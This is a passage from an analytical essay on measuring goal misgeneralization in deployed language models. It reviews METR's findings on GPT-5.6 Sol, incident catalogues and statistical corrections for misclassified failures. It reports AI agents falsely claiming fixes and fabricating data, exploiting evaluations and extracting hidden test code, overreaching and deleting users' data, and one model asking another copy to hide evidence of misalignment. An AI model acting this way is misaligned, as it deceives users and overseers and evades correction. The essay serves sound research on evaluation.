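| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Input hallucinations, such as pretending to have a tool | An imaginary tool supplies the missing result |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Misrepresenting coding work | A false report covers steps the model skipped |
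| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Not disclosing that a search tool was unavailable | An admission would show that the work was incomplete |

None of these categories records what in training caused the failure. OpenAI comes closest when it suggests that a deceptive model may be putting task completion first, but it doesn't identify what taught the model to pursue that goal.

Anthropic and OpenAI also draw the line between hallucination and deception differently. Anthropic counts pretending to have a tool as a hallucination, while OpenAI treats hiding the lack of one as deception. If a model invented search results, a comparison of the two companies' hallucination rates could therefore include the failure for Anthropic but miss it for OpenAI, where it could raise the deception score instead.

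A category named after the cause would help only if people applied it correctly. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) list goal misgeneralization next to specification gaming in a classification of AI agent failures. Their example of goal misgeneralization is an agent that sends spam to maximise "email responses". If training rewarded the number of responses, spam would have scored well, and the failure would be reward exploitation. Their example of specification gaming is an agent that marks a task complete without solving it. That could be goal misgeneralization if the agent had really solved every task it marked complete in training. These examples are illustrations rather than counted cases, but an analyst who used them as a guide could attribute real failures to the wrong cause.

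### One goal behind several scores

Separate scores can also hide a single goal that causes several kinds of failure. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) collects failures that people posted on the social network X. In one, a coding agent repeatedly claimed to have fixed a fault in a dashboard when it hadn't, then made up data to make the fix appear to work. It said it did this "so you'd stop being angry". The false claim looks like hallucination, the made-up data looks like task gaming, and the stated reason suggests sycophancy. A proxy goal of keeping the user satisfied could explain all three, although a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause.

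Separate tests of sycophancy, hallucination and task gaming can give identical published scores to models that fail for different reasons. Suppose two models each fail 10% of the time on each test. Model A has one proxy goal, keeping the user satisfied, which causes whichever failure is possible whenever an honest result would be disappointing. Model B has three unrelated faults.

The difference would appear only on tasks where all three failures were possible at once. If honest results would be disappointing on 10% of those tasks, model A would show all three failures on 10% of them. Model B would do so on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Separate scores can't show this, because each comes from its own set of prompts.

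A developer could look for a shared goal by making the same change to all three tests, such as having the user say they are tired of hearing about problems while keeping the tasks the same. If all three failure rates rose, a shared goal would be more likely. Making the tasks harder would be less informative, because a model that lacked ability would also fail all three tests more often.

The developer could also train away one failure and see whether the others become rarer. Anthropic did this and found that removing sycophancy reduced reward tampering. Either experiment could show that the failures are connected, but neither could show whether the shared goal came from correct feedback or a faulty reward.

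### How a scoring rule changes a result

Even a single test's result can depend on how the evaluator classifies what the model did. METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR estimated this horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol using over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

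METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation, or using methods the task forbids, to get a better result. In one task, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

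METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is more than 23 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour was the same in all three calculations. To see how this can happen, suppose a model attempts one long task ten times, succeeding honestly twice, failing honestly four times and cheating successfully four times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 33% (two out of six) if the evaluator discards the cheating runs, and 60% if cheating counts as success. Only the last rate is above half, so the task is within the model's horizon only if cheating counts as success.

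Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. With those runs discarded, the top of the interval for GPT-5.6 Sol is nearly 900 times the bottom. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR gave a range of 75 to 350 minutes, so the top was less than five times the bottom.

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models.

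Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring ability, since it gives a model no credit for work it didn't do. But it also groups runs in which the model couldn't do the task with runs in which it could have but cheated instead, and an investigator looking for a proxy goal needs to separate these. The most useful figures would be how often the model cheated on each task and how often it solved the same task when cheating was impossible. The investigator would also need the exact instructions, because METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks can influence how often a model cheats.

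METR focused this evaluation on capability rather than alignment, but it found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring. It reasoned that if OpenAI could catch cheating and concealment, it would probably catch more worrying tendencies too. In some incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR adds that it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A falling count of failures could therefore also reflect better concealment.

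### METR's catalogue of agent incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* records individual failures without first sorting them into sycophancy, hallucination or reward hacking. METR began collecting them for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In June 2026 the catalogue held 44 incidents in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intentions.

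| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own capability evaluations | 18 |
| Anthropic system cards | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Anonymous reports from companies in the assessment | 2 |

This total depends heavily on what METR chose to include. METR judged more than 100 solutions in its evaluations to be cheating, but included only the 18 it found most interesting in a quick, informal review. If it had included them all, the catalogue would have held more than 126 incidents. METR also excluded evaluations designed to elicit misaligned behaviour.

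METR found the public cases by having a language model search for documents, and it included every individual incident described in enough detail. A developer that publishes more detail will contribute more incidents. Thirteen came from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview and only one from its card for Claude Opus 4.6, but this doesn't show that Mythos Preview misbehaved 13 times as often. None of the public cases came from Google or Meta, which may mean only that they published fewer detailed accounts. METR believes most of the public cases happened in real use, which may include use by the developers' own staff.

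METR scores each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended) and deception (what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions). Each score has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. Claude Opus 4.7 then placed the incidents, including seven from its own system card, within each tier. Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

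These scores are more informative about goals than an error rate would be, because METR looks for deliberate departures from the user's intentions. An agent that merely misunderstood its instructions shouldn't be in the catalogue. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) also says that agents routinely deceived or overreached on hard tasks, either to complete them or to appear to. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

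This pattern is good evidence against a general goal of gaining power, but the agent could still be trying to complete the task by any means, or only to appear to have completed it. An evaluation could distinguish these two proxy goals by giving the agent a task it can finish honestly and a faulty scorer that reports failure anyway. Once the work was done, an agent that aims to look successful would still have a reason to tamper with the scorer, while one that cares only about finishing would not.

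METR also considered the incentives that the companies' training processes had created when it assessed the overall risk. But the scores for overreach and deception don't show whether training had rewarded the behaviour in a particular incident, so most of the catalogue can provide only possible cases of goal misgeneralization.

### The Loss of Control Observatory

The Loss of Control Observatory finds failures that developers haven't reported. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a research organisation in London, runs it with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. It searches X for posts that include an image or a link to a shared conversation. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe how they narrowed down posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026:

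| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search terms | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed a quick check by a language model | 183,420 |
| Posts that a stronger model scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents after the removal of duplicates | 698 |

The score from 0 to 9 rates how strong and credible the evidence is for scheming or related behaviour, not how severe the behaviour is. Shaffer Shane and colleagues define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what users or developers intend, and they also count behaviour that is either misaligned or covert but not both. They rate harm separately, from 0 (none) to 6 (catastrophic).

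Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, the minimum to qualify, and only 30 scored 7 or more. A minimum of 6 would have reduced the total to 182.

Removing duplicates also requires judgement. The researchers reduced 112 posts about the agent that deleted a Meta employee's emails to a single incident. But their software merged six unrelated cases of Claude deleting users' data, and they had to separate them by hand. They manually checked only groups of three or more posts, so some mistakes may remain in smaller groups.

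To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.70 out of 1, and Claude Opus 4.6 matched their combined ratings slightly better, at 0.77. This is good evidence that the model can replace a human reader in rating posts, but it doesn't show that either can identify a training cause.

The scoring rules exclude some of the cases that matter most for goal misgeneralization. Under these rules, the model should penalise hallucinations and ordinary errors unless there is evidence that the false statements were strategic, and should assume an ordinary error when in doubt. This reduces false alarms about scheming, but the observatory would probably leave out the chatbot that promised refunds it had not paid, because a transcript would show only a confident false statement.

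Monthly incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts that passed the first check increased only 1.7-fold. Models may have become more likely to misbehave, but people may also have used agents more or posted better evidence. Shaffer Shane and colleagues can't calculate a failure rate, because they don't know how many conversations went well.

Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports more than 300 incidents for July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, and more than 1,600 for the year so far. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) describes the July figure as a record and attributes it to findings shared with the Guardian. However, the observatory had already counted 319 incidents in the 32 days to 12 March, so July was not clearly worse unless its exact total was well above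 300 or the method had changed.

Counts of the same events can also differ widely between sources. The OECD's monitor filed the news about the July cases as one incident, titled *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), while the observatory found more than 300.

### What users' transcripts can show about goals

The observatory's evidence can sometimes help narrow down the cause of an incident. In its highest-scoring incident (8 out of 9), an agent publicly attacked a software maintainer after he rejected its code. The agent's owner later shared its system prompt, which contained no explicit instruction to behave this way. This makes the owner's instructions a less likely cause, but the agent's training could still have rewarded aggressive persistence, or it could have rewarded only honest persistence, which the agent then carried too far.

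Many of the most harmful incidents may not involve a wrong goal. In one, a user asked Google's coding tool Antigravity to clear a cache, and it deleted everything on the user's D: drive. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that cases like this could happen because a model interprets instructions poorly. That would make them capability failures, unless the tool could have worked out which files the user meant.

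Coding agents that publish code without permission are better candidates. Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest that specialist coding models may have an implicit goal of writing code, and that other specialist models could acquire similar goals from their training data and methods. They call the agents' persistence possible "goal guarding", which usually means trying to protect a goal from change. If the agents learned the goal from correct feedback, "goal misgeneralization" would describe their behavior better. This may have happened if every training task ended with code that the user wanted, so the agents never had to stop at a plan.

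An investigator could test this by giving an agent a problem that it can solve only without editing the code, such as a user's report of a fault caused by a wrong setting on their computer. An agent with the goal of writing code should edit the program anyway, whereas one with the goal of solving the problem should tell the user to change the setting. If the agent edits the program, the investigator still has to check that it could have identified the wrong setting and that training hadn't rewarded unnecessary edits.

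Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that transcripts alone can't establish how often a behaviour occurs across all use, what mechanism caused it, or whether it reflects a lasting tendency. They recommend combining transcripts with experiments and developers' internal data.

### What developers disclose about training

Only the developer holds the training records, so even evaluators with special access depend on it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the model's raw reasoning and information about internal incidents, but under a confidentiality agreement that required METR to get OpenAI's approval before publishing its report. METR says that this review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information.

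OpenAI's disclosures vary in how much they explain:

| Behaviour | What OpenAI has disclosed about training | Does this settle the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy in the 2025 GPT-4o update | A reward based on users' thumbs ratings likely amplified it | Not fully; reward exploitation is probable |
| GPT-5's tendency to deceive or cheat | How OpenAI trained the model to do it less | No |
| Fewer false reports from GPT-6 Astra than from GPT-5.6 Sol | Several changes to data and grading, without their separate effects | No |
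| The 2026 attack on Hugging Face | Some similar cheating earned rewards in training | Partly; most of the agents ran on an unreleased model |

None of the four establishes what caused a deployed model's behaviour. The GPT-4o account comes closest because it links a specific reward to a released product's behaviour.

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* describes how the company trained GPT-5 to acknowledge its limits or ask for clarification when a task was impossibly large or unclear, and to cope better when its environment failed. It doesn't describe what caused the problem, and the remedy's success doesn't identify the cause, because the remedy could work whether earlier training had rewarded pretending to succeed or had merely contained few such situations.

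Outsiders sometimes choose a cause before a developer has disclosed enough to support one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* applies the label "goal misgeneralization" to incidents from the summer of 2026. Goal misgeneralization is only a possible contributing cause of the Hugging Face attack, and rewarded cheating is better documented. Counting the attack as a confirmed case would add to the goal misgeneralization total without enough evidence, whereas the usual mistake is to leave cases out.

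Developers are also likely to disclose reward exploitation more often than goal misgeneralization. To show that a reward was faulty, a developer can publish examples from its records of bad behaviour that scored well. To support a finding of goal misgeneralization, it has to show that such examples were absent or very rare, and that the model learned its proxy goal from correct feedback. This takes a much more thorough search, and a developer that has already fixed the behaviour has little commercial reason to do one.

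## How to correct a count for misclassification

A published count of goal misgeneralization can be too low because some cases are recorded under other labels. Reclassifying the failures can correct this, but it also introduces errors, and when a cause is rare, false positives can outnumber the real cases. A recount is therefore useful only if the investigator also measures its error rate.

### Recoding a sample of failures

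Suppose a register contains 1,000 failures of deployed language models, with 600 filed as hallucination, 300 as sycophancy and 100 as reward hacking. Reading them all closely would take too long, so the investigator reads all 100 filed as reward hacking and a random 100 from each of the other two labels. A simple random sample of 300 would include only about 30 failures filed as reward hacking, the label most likely to contain cases of goal misgeneralization.

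The results then need weighting by label. If the coders flag 5 of the sampled hallucinations, 7 of the sycophantic answers and 14 of the reward hacks as goal misgeneralization, the full register should yield about 30, 21 and 14 flags, or 65 in total. Scaling up all 26 flags by the same factor would give 87.

Before coding starts, the investigator writes down the rules. The coders apply the four questions for judging a single failure, but they also need a rule for what counts as one failure. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many. The refund chatbot's 400 false messages could count as one case or 400, and either rule works if the coders apply it consistently.

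The rules must also cover failures with several causes. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, by Microsoft engineers Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), classified 156 serious faults in a system that runs AI models for customers, and assigned each fault the cause that appeared first in its incident summary. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, by Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), coded 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children and chose the cause closest to the harm. These rules could assign different causes to the same event, and both would tend to miss a goal the model learned months earlier in training. A count of training causes should let coders record every cause the evidence supports.

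It helps to test the rules on a sample first. At Microsoft, two raters tried a draft rulebook on about a fifth of the incidents, resolved their disagreements and revised the rules. An investigator who does this should leave the failures in the sample out when measuring agreement, because the raters have already discussed them.

Two coders then work without seeing each other's answers or the original labels. Consulting existing labels, as annotators do in Pittaras and McGregor's method, would let the old labelling habits affect the new figures.

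The coders also need a "cannot tell" option. Without one, they would probably answer "no" whenever the training records were missing, and the recount would not show how many cases were undetermined. Jiao and colleagues left the harm to the individual child unclassified in 112 incidents because the reports did not support any category.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

If two careful people applying the same rules often disagree, the count depends on who does the counting. Suppose these were the coders' first answers for the 100 failures filed as sycophancy:

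| | B: yes | B: no | B: cannot tell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: yes | 4 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| A: no | 1 | 50 | 9 | 60 |
| A: cannot tell | 3 | 9 | 20 | 32 |
| Total | 8 | 60 | 32 | 100 |

They gave the same answer for 4 + 50 + 20 = 74 failures. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance, since both coders say "no" most of the time. If each had answered at random, but with the same totals, they would have agreed on 0.08² + 0.60² + 0.32² = 0.469 of the failures, or about 47%. Cohen's kappa shows how much of the remaining room for agreement they achieved:

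κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.74 − 0.469) / (1 − 0.469) = 0.51.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Both coders called four of these failures goal misgeneralization, and they disagreed about another eight. Suppose they discuss those eight and accept three, which gives the seven flags in the example. Kappa should still come from their answers before the discussion.

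Percentage agreement is especially misleading for a rare cause. If two coders each flag 5 failures out of 100 and agree on only one of them, they give the same answer 92% of the time, but kappa is 0.16. *Automatic Detection of Causality in Requirement Artifacts* (2021), a study of software requirements, reports very low kappas for some categories despite agreement above 90%. The researchers consider this a paradox of kappa and prefer Gwet's AC1, which stays closer to the percentage. Kappa is the better guide for counting a rare failure, because it reflects how rarely the coders flag the same failures.

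### Published agreement figures

Kappa depends heavily on how easy the coding task is. In *AiCEF* (2022), a study of cybersecurity reports, two people reached a kappa of 0.98, but they were marking which words referred to an attacker, an attack or a victim, which is easier than working out why something failed.

*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) classified 150 faults with documented root causes in systems built from several AI components. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) sorted AI failures into six classes, and a second coder independently classified 20 of the failures. The table compares their results with those of the two studies that used different rules for multiple causes.

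| Material | Incidents coded twice | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's internal records | 31 | 0.89 |
| Faults with a documented root cause | 150 | 0.84, after two rounds of reconciling differences |
| Public reports of incidents involving children | 150 | 0.67 |
| Bajaj's collection of AI failures | 20 | 1.00 |

The 0.67 is Krippendorff's alpha, a similar statistic, and measures agreement on the type of failure. By convention, researchers draw firm conclusions only when alpha is above 0.80, so Jiao and colleagues treat their findings about types of failure as provisional.

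Internal engineering records are easier to code than press reports because they often state the cause. The Microsoft raters had error logs and reports in which engineers described the root cause of each fault. The coders of incidents involving children had to infer the cause from public accounts, and they agreed least where categories overlapped, such as improper and malicious use. Microsoft's rule of taking the earliest cause in the summary probably also improved agreement, since people can apply it consistently even when it leads them to the wrong cause.

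For goal misgeneralization, the training record is the equivalent of an engineering log. Microsoft's logs covered how its models ran but not what their training had rewarded, so coders with similar access would still often have to answer "cannot tell".

The perfect agreement on 20 incidents proves little, because two coders who agree on 90% of incidents overall will agree on 20 in a row about 12% of the time. Bajaj discloses that the second coder wrote a paper that Bajaj cites as related work. The two may therefore have already thought about such failures in similar ways, and coders without that shared background might agree less.

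Perfect agreement between the coders also doesn't make the labels suitable for counting causes. Two of the incidents involved invented legal advice or citations. The mechanism was hallucination, but both coders filed them under the class for legal and safety consequences.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Coders can agree and still be wrong, because they can make the same mistake. To correct a count, the investigator needs the coders' sensitivity (the share of real cases they catch) and specificity (the share of other failures they correctly leave out). Only a "yes" adds to the count, so a real case marked "cannot tell" lowers sensitivity.

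Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 failures in the register are goal misgeneralization. With a sensitivity of 80%, the coders would catch 16 of them. With a specificity of 95%, they would also wrongly flag 5% of the other 980, which is 49. If they read the whole register, they would therefore flag 65 failures, the number the weighted sample suggested, but only about a quarter of those flags would be right.

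The Rogan–Gladen formula, which epidemiologists use to correct the results of imperfect medical tests, works backwards from the 65. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it from the fact that flags consist of real cases and false alarms:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share).

Solving for the true share gives

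true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The corrected rate here is (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.015 / 0.75 = 0.02, or 20 failures in 1,000. Applying the formula to each label separately gives 12 cases under reward hacking, 8 under sycophancy and none under hallucination, so all 30 hallucination flags are false alarms. This assumes that the coders are equally accurate with every label. If they aren't, each label needs its own sensitivity and specificity.

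The answer depends heavily on specificity. With 65 flags and a sensitivity of 80%, the formula gives:

| Assumed specificity | Corrected number of cases |
|---|---|
| 93% | −7 |
| 94% | 7 |
| 95% | 20 |
| 96% | 33 |

Sensitivity matters much less. If it were 60% instead of 80%, the corrected count would rise only from 20 to 27. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains that false alarms cause most of the error when a category is rare, because there are so many non-cases to mislabel.

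A negative estimate means that the assumed rates don't fit the observed flags. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, sets the estimate to zero whenever the flagged share falls below the false alarm rate. False alarms could then account for all the flags, but real cases may still exist. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when coders do barely better than chance, because the denominator approaches zero.

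To estimate sensitivity and specificity, the investigator needs a set of failures with known causes, which controlled experiments can supply. For example, the investigator could write up failures from the models that learned to pick option A as ordinary incident reports, mix them in with the others and see how the coders classify them. Edwards and colleagues stress that the rates must also hold in the main study. If planted cases are easier to recognise than natural ones, the estimate of sensitivity will be too high and the corrected count too low.

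The set also has to be large. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant people (5.3%) tested positive for HIV, and the correction reduces this to 2.4%. But the estimate of specificity came from only 32 uninfected people, so the standard error of the corrected figure is 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the figure itself. In the invented register, even a set of 50 known cases and 2,000 known non-cases would leave a 95% interval from zero to about 44 cases.

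Relabelling can inflate a count as easily as existing labels can deflate it. A register with no heading for goal misgeneralization would show zero cases instead of 20. An uncorrected recount would give 65, which is further from the true count.

### Reclassifying 6,639 incidents with language models

Language models could make recoding much cheaper, and the same correction applies to their labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating a model's sensitivity and specificity from examples with known labels. Models can be less reliable than people. When three people tagged five incidents for *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), their tags overlapped by 71% on average, whereas ChatGPT's overlap with human coders was about 55%.

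Lambros and Wilson (2026) tried this on a large scale in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*. They help lead the project behind the OWASP Top 10, an expert ranking of security risks in software built on language models, and wanted to compare the ranking with real incidents. Their results show how much error a large recount can contain, but not how common goal misgeneralization is, because none of their 20 categories refers to a learned goal.

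Three language models, from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, each classified 6,639 incidents. Nearly all came from databases of software vulnerabilities, with 342 from the AIAAIC repository. One reviewer classified 1,200 incidents by hand to measure the models' accuracy. The researchers also measured precision, the share of incidents in a category that belong there, partly through 323 further checks. Precision ranged from 93% for prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions to a model, to 13% for weaknesses in the databases that models search.

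Many errors involved similar categories. An attacker may expose a model's hidden instructions to override them, so one incident can fit two categories. Coders would have similar trouble distinguishing goal misgeneralization from reward exploitation whenever a report left out the training signal.

Lambros and Wilson corrected the counts with a statistical model that allows for both wrong labels and missed cases. The corrected figures leave the ranking very uncertain, and some categories could plausibly rank anywhere from 6th to 20th out of 20. Adjusting for missed cases also cannot recover a category that a classifier never uses. The classifier behind their baseline ranking never marked an incident as outside all the categories, although about 38% of the hand-labelled incidents were.

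The models' votes may have biased the hand-labelled set. The reviewer first classified each incident without seeing the votes, and disagreed with the models' consensus 75% of the time. After seeing the votes, the reviewer overrode the consensus for 553 of the 1,200 incidents, or 46%. The reviewer evidently moved towards the consensus in many cases. The votes may have helped the reviewer notice something they had missed, or may have anchored their judgement. A second human coder could have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

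Lambros and Wilson acknowledge this limitation, and they published the blind labels alongside the final ones so others can check them. Their paper, which has not been peer reviewed, also reports a kappa of 0.20. It measures agreement between the experts' ranking and the ranking from incidents, not agreement between the coders.

### What a count of zero shows

A count of zero is weak evidence that a failure is rare if people were unlikely to recognise each case. If 20 cases exist and people have a 5% chance of recognising each one, the probability that they miss all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

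| Chance of recognising each case | Probability of a zero count if 20 cases exist | Most cases that could exist with at least a 5% chance of a zero count |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 58 |
| 20% | 1.2% | 13 |
| 50% | About one in a million | 4 |

These figures assume that recognising one case doesn't change the chance of recognising another, which is doubtful for goal misgeneralization. Suppose all 20 cases involve one model, and there is a 50% chance that its developer will search the training records, find the cause and report it. Each case still has a 50% chance of recognition, but the count will be zero half the time instead of about once in a million times.

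*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a count of zero caused by a shared obstacle of this kind. The study examined one company's agent for taking food and drink orders. The agent's automatic failure check flagged none of 100 test conversations, but people who read the transcripts confirmed 23 distinct defects.

A language model that scored a set of 220 conversations wrote 114 notes about faults in the shopping cart or in confirming an order. It scored 113 of them under "brand voice", because the only other headings were intent and personalisation. The automatic check did not use these scores, and failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed rule.

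The Rogan–Gladen formula can't turn that zero into an estimate. A check that can never flag this kind of defect has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, which makes the formula's denominator zero. The same would be true of a register with no heading for learned goals. The company learned about the defects only because people read the transcripts.

### Reasons to think the failure is rare

A zero that proves little is still compatible with there being few cases, and there are some good reasons to expect few.

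Varied training data should eliminate many proxy goals, and changing even a few levels helped in CoinRun. If only 0.01% of a million training tasks distinguish a proxy goal from the intended one, a language model will still encounter 100 such tasks.

But even a million conversations can't distinguish confirming a refund from checking that it went through if every refund in them succeeds. Hadshar noted in 2023 that AI systems very often meet conditions that differ systematically from their training, and that researchers had not solved how to make them robust to this. If broad training keeps the failure rare, the remaining cases should cluster around new uses, such as a tool developers have just added to a product. A recount could check this by comparing the date of each case with the date the tool became available.

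Developers also retrain or withdraw models after finding faults, as OpenAI did with its sycophantic GPT-4o update. This limits how long a fault lasts, but failures before the repair still belong in the count. A quick repair may make them harder to classify if the developer discards the old version without investigating it. Repairs can also be incomplete. Some of the models that learned to pick option A in mathematics still did so on other subjects after retraining. Retraining is a good reason to expect few failures at any one time, but it doesn't explain why several years of records contain at most one candidate.

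Hadshar's point that developers are unlikely to release badly misgeneralized systems is more persuasive. However, the people who design pre-release tests may overlook the same situations that training didn't cover, so many subtle cases could still get through.

The public count may be low because testing keeps badly misgeneralized systems from being released. A developer could check this by having coders classify a mixture of failures from internal testing and from released products, without telling them which were which. If the explanation is right, goal misgeneralization should account for a larger share of the internal failures. If the shares are similar, testing is probably not the reason the public count is low.
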